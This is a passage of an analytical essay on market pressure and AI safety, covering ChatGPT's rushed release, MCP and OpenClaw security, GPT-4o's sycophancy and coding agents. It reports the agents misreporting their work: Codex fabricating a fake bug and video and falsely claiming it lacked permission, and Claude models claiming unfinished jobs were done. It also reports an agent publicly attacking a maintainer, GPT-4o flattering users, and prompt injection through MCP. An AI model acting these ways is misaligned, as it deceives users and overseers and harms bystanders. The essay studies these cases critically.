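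The method also did less for other people than for users. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm when they trained the model, but reversed this order when they evaluated it. They thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually did what the user asked even if that could hurt someone. When they told it to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better than GPT-3, and when they asked for toxic text it was much worse. They also acknowledged that the model learned the preferences of their contractors and of OpenAI's researchers and customers, who do not represent everyone the model affects.

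ChatGPT had these problems too. VentureBeat reported that on the day of its release, a user got it to write about the health benefits of eating crushed glass. Within two months, school districts including New York City's had banned it because pupils could use it for homework, so it also created problems for teachers who had not chosen it. Altman said "it's a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now".

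OpenAI was therefore less cautious about releasing ChatGPT than its rivals were about releasing their own chatbots, but there is no good evidence that ChatGPT was less aligned than theirs. The case is stronger evidence for Gabriel's claim about incomplete products than for a claim that misaligned products win.

### Did ChatGPT displace its rivals?

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and had more than 30 million after two months. It was free to use, although each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents, probably adding up to millions of dollars a week. OpenAI could afford this because Microsoft was investing $10 billion in it. At about the same time, Roose noted, Anthropic was reportedly trying to raise $300 million. Investors' money made ChatGPT cheap for its users, unlike Unix, which had been cheap because it was small.

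Amodei later called the decision to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". He can't know how Claude would have done if Anthropic had released it first, and BlenderBot shows that an early release can go unnoticed. But his guess is plausible, and it reflects poorly on his company's business sense.

Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI still has the largest audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. News reports such as the Serbian *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026) attribute all of them to ChatGPT, but OpenAI wrote of its "collective" users, who may include people who use only its other products.

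A weekly count like this can't be compared directly with a monthly one, which includes people who use a product only once a month. If 100 people each open an app on one random day a month, it has 100 monthly users but only about 23 in an average week. If they all open it every day, both counts are 100. So if Google's Gemini app, the successor to Bard, had 1 billion monthly users, it could have anywhere from about 230 million to 1 billion weekly users. OpenAI must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, because its monthly count includes everyone in its weekly one. It would therefore be ahead if both companies counted people in the same way, but its weekly audience could be anywhere from a fifth larger than Gemini's to five times as large.

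Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. This is different from the number of users, because one person can make many visits.

Counts of individual users are a poor measure of Anthropic's success because it sold to companies from the start. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that many of Claude's early customers were businesses that wanted a predictable model that didn't make things up. A chatbot's mistakes can hurt the company that offers it to customers, so that company has a reason to pay for a more careful model. Anthropic found such buyers even though it lost the consumer lead. Waiting may still have hurt it, since an earlier release might have won the same businesses and a larger public audience.

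Increasing returns seem weaker here than they were for x86. OpenAI can use feedback from its users to improve its models, and people may not want to move their saved conversations or learn a new program. But a user doesn't need the same chatbot as everyone else, and can easily use two. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, written for the third anniversary of the launch, describes technical advantages that rivals matched within months and a lead that kept changing hands. According to media reports cited by CTV News, OpenAI passed a billion users later in 2026 than it had expected because of stronger competition.

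Even so, ChatGPT kept the largest audience while the lead in quality passed between chatbots. Habit or a well-known name could explain that. We can't tell from the totals how many people left one chatbot for another and how many added a second. OpenAI went from 900 million weekly users in late February to 1.2 billion in September. While the whole market is growing like that, a rival can gain users without taking any from ChatGPT. To measure switching, we would need to follow the same people over time.

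### Pressure to release sooner

ChatGPT had a faster and clearer effect on how long its rivals were willing to wait. Google declared a "code red" that December, and by February it was working on more than a dozen AI tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a New York Times report that Google had proposed a shorter process for assessing possible harms. Google released Bard in March, about three months after its leaders had explained why they needed to be conservative. The news article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes unease over the lower standards Google applied to Bard.

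The speed of Google's change suggests that ChatGPT was the main cause, though Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, given Dean's remark about getting the technology into products. ChatGPT's launch gave Google a competitor to fear and showed that millions of people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, which made a release look less risky.

In the interview NDTV reported, Amodei said that after another company released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that "the arms race has kicked off" and that it could now release Claude. He thinks Anthropic's wait "probably" gained the world "a few months".

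A company can feel this pressure before anyone has launched. Suppose that three more months of testing are worth 2 points to a company, but that it loses 5 points if a rival launches in the meantime. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of a rival launching is below 40 percent. Two such companies will both wait if each expects the other to wait. They will both rush if each expects the other to rush, which leaves each 2 points worse off than if both had waited.

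OpenAI's decision fits this pattern. Its executives reportedly hurried because they feared other companies' chatbots, but Anthropic had chosen to hold Claude back and Google was in no rush. If they had those two in mind, they were hurrying to beat companies that weren't yet trying to release a chatbot first.

Anthropic's restraint might have helped if OpenAI had known about it and believed it would last. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, treated Anthropic's delay as an example of a "costly signal", an action that makes a promise believable because whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. (One of the researchers, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time.) The delay was certainly costly, but Anthropic published its account of it in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out and too late to reassure the executives who had ordered the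 launch.

The pressure to release quickly has continued since. In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the contest "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them. More recently, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Daily Sabah (*Anthropic vs. OpenAI*) that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet on OpenAI following soon, "and vice versa". Such closely timed releases leave little time for work that would delay a launch, though they don't prove that either company has skipped safety work.

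Google and Anthropic held back chatbots in 2022, and the success of Gemini and Claude is good evidence that waiting did not leave them unable to compete. It is weak evidence of whether they are still as willing to wait. Pressure to keep pace can make a company less cautious, which is harder to detect than displacement because the company can keep growing.

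## MCP and OpenClaw: agent software that spread before it was secured

An agent can do harm directly because it can read files, send messages and run programs, whereas a chatbot does harm mainly when somebody acts on what it writes. Two projects did a lot to give agents that kind of access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to use other programs and data. OpenClaw is a free personal agent that takes requests through messaging apps and carries them out on its owner's computer. One developer started it as a weekend project a year after MCP's release. Both spread fast, and most of the security work came afterwards.

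MCP and OpenClaw are mostly evidence of how much insecurity people will accept, rather than how much misalignment. A system is insecure if people without permission can use it or make it do things, and misaligned if its own aims are bad. An agent can have either problem without the other.

### How MCP works

David Soria Parra, who created MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers, was tired of copying text into Claude and copying the answers out. In the Stack Overflow interview *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), he compares a model without connections to a brain in a jar. Programmers could already connect a model to a database or a calendar, but each pairing of an application with a data source needed its own connector, so 10 applications and 100 sources would need 1,000 connectors. If they all follow one standard, each needs only one piece of software, for a total of 110.

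The piece on the application's side is the client, and the piece on the data's side is the server, which may be a small program on the user's own computer. Suppose somebody asks an AI application whether they are free on Thursday:

1. The calendar's server gives the application a list of its tools, such as "search events", with a short description of each.
2. The application passes the list to the model along with the question.
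3. The model asks to use the search tool for Thursday.
4. The application sends that request to the server, which looks up the date and returns the events.
5. The model reads the events and answers.

A developer doesn't have to build much to support MCP. The first specification required only a common message format and rules for opening and closing a connection, and left the rest optional, including tools. Soria Parra says tool descriptions can be loose because a fairly intelligent model works out when and how to use the tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* suggested that Claude could write the server, and Anthropic released ready-made servers alongside it for services such as Google Drive and Slack.

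### What the first version left out

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no rules for checking who was calling a server or what that caller was allowed to do. The protocol's *Overview* (2024) said such checks were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and that developers could devise their own.

This was reasonable for the software they had. Willison (2024) explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that Claude's desktop application started the servers itself, on the same computer, and exchanged messages with them directly. A program you run on your own computer usually has your access already, so a login would add little. But developers also wanted servers on the internet, where anybody can send a request. C's memory errors had likewise become more dangerous when programs written for isolated machines went online.

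In March 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) added login rules based on OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". OAuth gives an application a token, which grants limited access, instead of the user's password. In June Model Context Protocol required applications to state which server a token was for, because a malicious server might otherwise collect tokens meant for another. The July 2026 version tightened the checks on login services and began to phase out a method that lets unknown applications register themselves. But the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), still call authorization "OPTIONAL", so a server without it is what Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) calls "a conformant implementation". Some servers, such as one that gives out weather forecasts, ought to be open to everyone.

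Leaving authorization out of the first version of MCP saved developers a lot of work. OAuth generally relies on an application and a login service being set up to work together in advance. MCP is supposed to let any application connect to any server, so its designers had to extend OAuth. Soria Parra says MCP is sometimes hard to implement "mostly because of OAuth". According to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Omitting it kept the first version simple but left the problem to whoever ran a server, much as early Unix left other programmers to handle interrupted system calls.

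MCP's maintainers have been more willing than Berkeley's Unix developers were to break old software to fix a flaw. The July release removed the exchange of messages that used to open every connection, and the maintainers plan to remove self-registration too. Under their new policy, features marked for removal keep working for at least twelve months. Such changes are easier for MCP than they were for Unix because the standard is less than two years old and many developers use its official software kits.

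### How MCP became the standard

OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP within about four weeks of each other in spring 2025. Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* reports that MCP had by then overtaken OpenAPI, an older format for describing web services, in stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAPI lets a developer state what login a service needs but doesn't require one, so MCP did not overtake a stricter standard.

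Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers by December 2025. The following July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the downloads at more than 400 million. These figures show growth but greatly overstate the number of people using the kits, because automated systems often download a kit again each time they rebuild a program. The standard also had increasing returns, because new applications and servers made each other more useful.

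Anthropic also gave up ownership of MCP on 9 December 2025, donating it to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many shared software projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects. Engineers from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft were already helping to run MCP, and the transfer gave rivals one less reason to develop their own standard.

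### How many servers are open

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tried to count the MCP servers that anybody can use. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines and services on the internet, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

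Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) let any caller use their tools without logging in. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and the remaining 2,312 required a fixed key, which works like a password.

The first figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. Their count also treats a forgotten demonstration the same as a server with a million users. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists only about 950 servers, and millions of people use those every day. If most popular servers require a login, open servers could account for far less than 40 percent of actual use.

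But one of the open servers they examined was connected to a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use and had left out the login by mistake, so anyone who found it could look up more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many open servers they examined, so it's hard to know how common this is. If one in a hundred open servers were similar, there would be about 32. Such a mistake mainly harms the customers, who never chose MCP and probably hadn't heard of it.

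Servers with a login weren't necessarily safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers closely and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common, found in 96.6 percent of them, was too few checks on applications that registered themselves. An attacker might use this flaw to trick someone into approving a login that gives the attacker access. However, these 119 were only 5 percent of the OAuth servers, and they were probably less secure than average. All of them allowed self-registration, the source of the most common flaw, and the researchers couldn't test 316 others because of strict company controls.

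In July 2026 *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined 414 servers and found weaknesses in how 380 of them (92 percent) checked their callers. Unlike Zhou's figure, this one includes servers that had a login but handled it badly, so it doesn't mean that the problem had more than doubled since Zhou's study. The same researchers found 464 live servers in one search, but 193 of them were missing from the next search three days later, which is consistent with many of them being short-lived experiments.

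### Loose and strict standards

In *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, Dash (2025) defends MCP partly because it is loose. Anil Dash worked on blogging software in the 2000s, when many websites shared their data through open standards. He thinks the MCP specification is mediocre, "very nearly just a vague set of ideas", but says that slightly vague standards win on the web if everybody adopts them quickly. He says HTML, the language of web pages, was "a garbage spec" too. Dash tells programmers who want to improve on a common standard that "better is worse", because any departure from the standard is worse.

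Dash's slogan sounds like Gabriel's, but his reasoning is closer to the case of x86. Gabriel's winners spread because they were simple to implement. Dash values MCP because everybody uses the same thing, and a strict standard that everybody used would have the same advantage. MCP's looseness helped only to the extent that it led people to adopt it.

It probably did so at first, given how much time developers now spend on logins. But OpenAI and Google announced their support around the time the first login rules appeared, and downloads quadrupled in 2026 while the project was tightening those rules. Stricter rules didn't drive developers away, though authorization stayed optional, so we can't tell what effect a compulsory login would have had.

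Dash called MCP's security risks "enormously high" and predicted that nobody would fix them until some really bad violations reached the press. He was too pessimistic about the standard, which had gained login rules two months before he wrote. He was closer to the truth about the servers, because changing the standard does not update software that people have already put online. A year later, two-fifths of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found still had no login.

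The comparison with HTML also fails for security. A browser can infer what the author of a badly written page intended, and a wrong inference usually spoils only the layout. MCP benefits even more from this tolerance, since a model can interpret descriptions that are too vague for ordinary software. But a server can't safely infer whether a stranger should have access to someone's phone number.

The security researchers want stricter protection, but their results also show why stricter rules aren't enough. The operators of those 119 servers all tried to use OAuth, and all made mistakes. Gabriel similarly complained that the right thing is hard to implement. Soria Parra says companies commonly get around this by setting up one gateway to handle all logins and keeping simple, open servers behind it. That is sensible as long as nobody connects one of those servers directly to the internet.

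Better defaults would help more than more written rules. The official software kits could make servers refuse unknown callers unless the developer declared the server public. The developer of a weather server would then need to change one setting, and the company with the customer database would have noticed its mistake at once.

Logins can't prevent every attack, however. A model receives its user's request and the contents of an e-mail or web page as one stretch of text, so a stranger can hide instructions in the page and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection, and it resembles SQL injection, which also exploits the mixing of commands with data. Soria Parra says the weakness belongs to the models and that MCP only "amplifies" it. He is right about the cause, but MCP is a large part of the reason that so many models now read strangers' text while they have access to private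 data. As one remedy, his colleagues are working on a rule that would bar an application handling health records from connecting to any other server, so the records couldn't leak to one. The rule would also remove much of the convenience that made people adopt MCP.

### A personal agent with the run of the computer

Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, published the first code for OpenClaw on 25 November 2025. He called it WhatsApp Relay, then Clawd, and changed the name again after Anthropic's lawyers objected that it sounded like Claude. It became popular after a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News in late January. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars and 2 million visitors in a single week. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars in mid-February, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026)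 gives about 388,000 for late August. People can star a project without using it, so these figures measure interest rather than the number of users.

OpenClaw connects a model of the user's choice to the user's computer and messaging apps, and runs continuously in the background. People use it to manage calendars, summarise e-mail and send reminders. Neurohive (2026) claims that OpenClaw sends no data to outside servers, but this is true only if the model runs on the user's machine and the agent uses no online services. With a model such as Claude or GPT, whatever the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model.

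More careful agents were available. IBM contrasts OpenClaw with agents whose provider controls the model, the tools and the security together for reliability and safety. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, was new at about the time OpenClaw became famous. OpenAI's Operator, which worked in a web browser on OpenAI's own computers, had come out in January 2025, ten months before OpenClaw, so OpenClaw didn't win attention by arriving first.

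OpenClaw's main advantage was probably its access to the user's computer. According to Fortune (2026), Steinberger was won over when his agent began to solve problems he hadn't programmed it for, such as transcribing a voice message. An agent can improvise like that only if it is free to use whatever it finds on the computer, and the same freedom makes it dangerous when something goes wrong. While C's users would gladly have had memory safety if it had no drawbacks, many of OpenClaw's users wanted the access that made it risky, and they complained when its maintainers restricted which files it could reach.

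### The flaws and the repairs

Some of OpenClaw's flaws were ordinary mistakes. In OpenClaw's own published account, Steinberger lists faulty logins, confusion about who was allowed to do what, and ways for the agent to act without proper approval or escape the sandbox that limits what it can access. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports. It published 535, nearly five a day, and closed 746 (57 percent) as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, it published 14.

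The project had a reason to be strict because it was judging reports about itself, but many of the reports it rejected do sound worthless. Some, for example, complained that the agent could run commands, which it was designed to do. A high number of published flaws also partly reflects how many people were looking for them. We can't conclude that OpenClaw had more flaws than its commercial rivals, whose code outsiders mostly can't inspect, although OpenClaw's broad access could make each flaw more serious.

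Gabriel's prediction that popularity brings repair fits OpenClaw well. Nvidia lent engineers, Tencent added full-time maintainers, and OpenAI supplied a tool that looks for security flaws. The maintainers moved functions out of the core program so there was less to attack, stopped keeping passwords where the model could read them, and began testing the whole agent on every proposed change. This happened within about six months, whereas C's users waited decades for Rust. Popularity also brought a lot of useless work. Some contributors used AI to submit hundreds of changes at once, and others copied people's contributions to build a reputation as trustworthy.

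Users lost some features because of the repairs. Steinberger says most of the new protections address threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most users never face. The maintainers accepted that some things would work less well for a person with one computer because companies were now running OpenClaw too. In this case the pressure to be careful came from customers with more to lose, as it did with Anthropic's early business customers.

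Steinberger and some security researchers still disagree about what OpenClaw should be blamed for. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they had switched off the safeguards and given the agents very broad powers. He says OpenClaw "is built for one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. He describes the design fairly, just as the Unix manual was accurate about interrupted calls. But people don't always use software as its manual recommends, and the project itself has since moved towards shared use. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists collaboration among the main changes in the version it covered that September.

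After losing up to $10,000 a month running OpenClaw, Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and handed the project to an independent foundation. OpenClaw remains in active development, and the documentation for *v2026.10.1* (2026) has whole pages on whom an agent should trust and how to store passwords. In November the foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, was trying to win over large companies, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

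### Did it take users from more careful agents?

There is no good evidence that OpenClaw took users from Operator, Cowork or any other careful agent. *Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw attracted more Google searches than Claude Code, but people also search for things they have only heard about in the news. Neither searches nor stars show how many OpenClaw users had given up another agent.

It seems more likely that OpenClaw drew people to agents in general. People could run it alongside a commercial agent, and those who used it with Claude or GPT were still customers of Anthropic or OpenAI. It also encouraged others to sell safer versions. The owner of AI.com, who had paid $70 million for the name, advertised an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" around the time of the Super Bowl. Willison thought the product looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve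 a username. Still, the advertisement suggests that the owner thought security would help sell an agent.

One incident comes closer to misalignment than to insecurity. In February 2026 an agent apparently running on OpenClaw offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, turned it down. Willison describes how the agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and of hurting the project. None of this required a break-in. If the agent's owner had told it to fight rejections, it was obeying a bad instruction. If not, it was pursuing something that neither its owner nor its developers wanted, and fixing the login or sandbox would not have changed its aim.

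## GPT-4o and coding agents: misaligned behaviour that users accepted

An agent is unlikely to win customers by attacking strangers, but it might win them by flattering its users or by telling them a job is finished when it isn't. AI products have done both, and people have kept using them.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so the update was misaligned with OpenAI's intentions. It is harder to say whether it was misaligned with users' intentions, because the users who tested it liked it.

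### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Like InstructGPT, GPT-4o learned to write answers that earned high scores. By 2025 the scores combined several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the older signals and 5 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI thinks something like this happened. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been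 holding sycophancy in check".

Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. The users who got the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, disliked the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it despite these concerns because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

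According to a New York Times account relayed by The Decoder, the update won the A/B test because people returned to ChatGPT more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts conflict about how clear the warning was, but in both the company trusted its user data over its experts.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The updated model had flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users complained the excessive flattery made the model unusable.

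Users' reactions got the update released and then helped get it withdrawn within days. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. That is plausible, since a compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them by the tenth time. It also makes the episode weaker evidence that misalignment sells than the A/B test suggests. People accepted the flattery when they saw it in small amounts and had no reason to look for it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy directly and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

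### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, without notice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which another user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman relented the next day, and by 12 August GPT-4o was available again to all paying users.

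These users wanted back the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had restored in April after withdrawing the worst one, so they weren't necessarily demanding flattery. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) also describes anger at the router, a new system that chose which model would answer each question, and at the resulting loss of control. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. People defended GPT-4o for the rapport they had built with it over months, but they also argued about whether its replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had behaved reasonably. These posts came from a protest campaign, so they don't show how many users felt this way.

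Still, OpenAI had been trying to fix some of what the protesters missed. The company had said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it listed lower emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might move sensitive or emotional conversations to a model other than the one the user had chosen. Wu also quotes an OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

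OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). With about 900 million weekly users that month, that was probably fewer than 900,000 people. The percentage understates how many wanted the model, because only paying customers could choose it and GPT-5's successors were the default. But it suggests that most people were not attached enough to GPT-4o to seek it out. The protest had more effect on later models. OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users a control for the model's warmth.

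### Experiments on flattery

Protests and A/B tests don't separate flattery from everything else people like about a model, but an experiment can vary the flattery alone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each chosen post to be in the wrong, but 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

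They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. One also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants were told it came from a human or an AI. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The table gives the effect of flattery in points, on scales that ran up to seven.

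| Effect of the flattering reply | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, human or AI label (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
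| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Many participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair, which makes the flaw hard for users to spot.

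However, the comparison rather favoured the flattering AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that the researchers told the other AI in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred the flattering AI only because they disliked being condemned by the other. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral AI to compare with, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked people whether they would come back, and those who said yes might not have done so.

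In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then chose which to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the flattering AI, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

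This is better evidence that people prefer flattery, though a second AI had removed the approving language from the neutral AI's replies, which may have made them sound cold. Nearly half the participants chose one of the other two AIs. If real customers split the same way, a company could do good business selling a candid AI.

The same team ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with an assigned AI. By the end, people with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to their friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

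A company deciding how to adjust its model needs a different comparison, between its current model and a more or less flattering version. Naveed and Fain (2026) made this comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They instructed an objective version to put accuracy above agreement, instructed two others to be flattering, and left a fourth unchanged. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, the unchanged one 59.6 percent and the most flattering one 8.7 percent.

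About 400 people then used these versions, half to discuss political questions and half to get comments on e-mails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate either flattering version above the ordinary one. The finished e-mails were about equally good in every group.

If that result holds generally, a company loses approval by making its model more candid and gains none by making it more flattering, so it has a reason to keep the current amount of flattery. That fits what happened to GPT-4o, whose usual flattery bothered few people until an update increased it. But each group had only about 50 people, so the study could easily have missed a small advantage for the flattering versions.

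### A flaw that attracts users

The users Gabriel described tolerated flaws because the software offered something else they wanted. Fixing such a flaw made the software more attractive, so Gabriel could expect popular software to get fixed.

Flattery is part of what attracts users, so a company that removes it may make its product less popular, at least at first. A flattering product can win without being simple, cheap or early. This is closer to Gabriel's "intersection effect", the pull of tastes that a huge audience shares, since most people like to hear that they were right. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

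They may be too pessimistic. OpenAI withdrew the April update under public pressure, and it retired GPT-4o although some paying customers objected. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. A person can sincerely want honest advice and still enjoy flattering advice more. What a company measures partly determines which of these wishes it serves. A thumbs-up button records how someone feels about a single answer, and OpenAI now says it wants to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

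Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the product. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise after a quarrel, the other person is harmed too but cannot rate the chatbot's response.

### Coding agents that claim to have finished

Programmers who use AI agents usually want the job done and have no reason to prefer a false report that it is, but the agents give such reports anyway. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which of many changes to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named a change outside the dates he had given, then one or two that were obviously wrong, and then a plausible one. When he asked for proof, it replied that it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

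Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission, and offered one from a different browser setup. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu still had doubts, so he tried it by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to produce a fake bug. This was misaligned in a small way, not just a failure to find a bug, because Codex fabricated evidence of success, which nobody had asked it to do.

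Luu says anyone would immediately fire a person who did this. But he wondered "how can I get more of this?" and began to use agents more and more.

This is less foolish than it sounds. Suppose a job takes 8 hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 1 hour. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the programmer does the job by hand whenever it fails, the average time is

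1 + 8(1 − p) hours,

which is less than 8 as long as p is above 1/8. An agent that fails four times out of five, and claims success every time, still brings the average down to 7.4 hours. If checking takes 6 hours instead, the agent has to succeed more than three times out of four. Programmers can therefore afford a dishonest agent when its lies are cheap to catch.

Luu is well placed to catch them. He spent ten years at Centaur, a processor design company where about 1,000 machines ran tests day and night for some 40 engineers. The engineers did not routinely review each other's code, yet they shipped fewer than one serious bug a year. Luu is comfortable releasing AI-written code that no person has read if it has been through similar tests. Few software companies have such tests, and he thinks software in general is getting worse even though testing has become easier.

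The calculation assumes that checking catches every failure. That is least likely on large, vague jobs, where agents also seem to misreport most. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such misreporting, drawing mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On difficult jobs, these models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the hardest parts, then list everything they had done, sometimes with tick marks. If the researcher asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they hadn't.

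Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but the original agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the job was done. This occasionally happened even when the researcher had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better, so a good review was surprisingly weak evidence of real progress. The Bun rewrite also relied on AI reviewers, but it had automatic tests as well, and an agent's write-up can't change their results.

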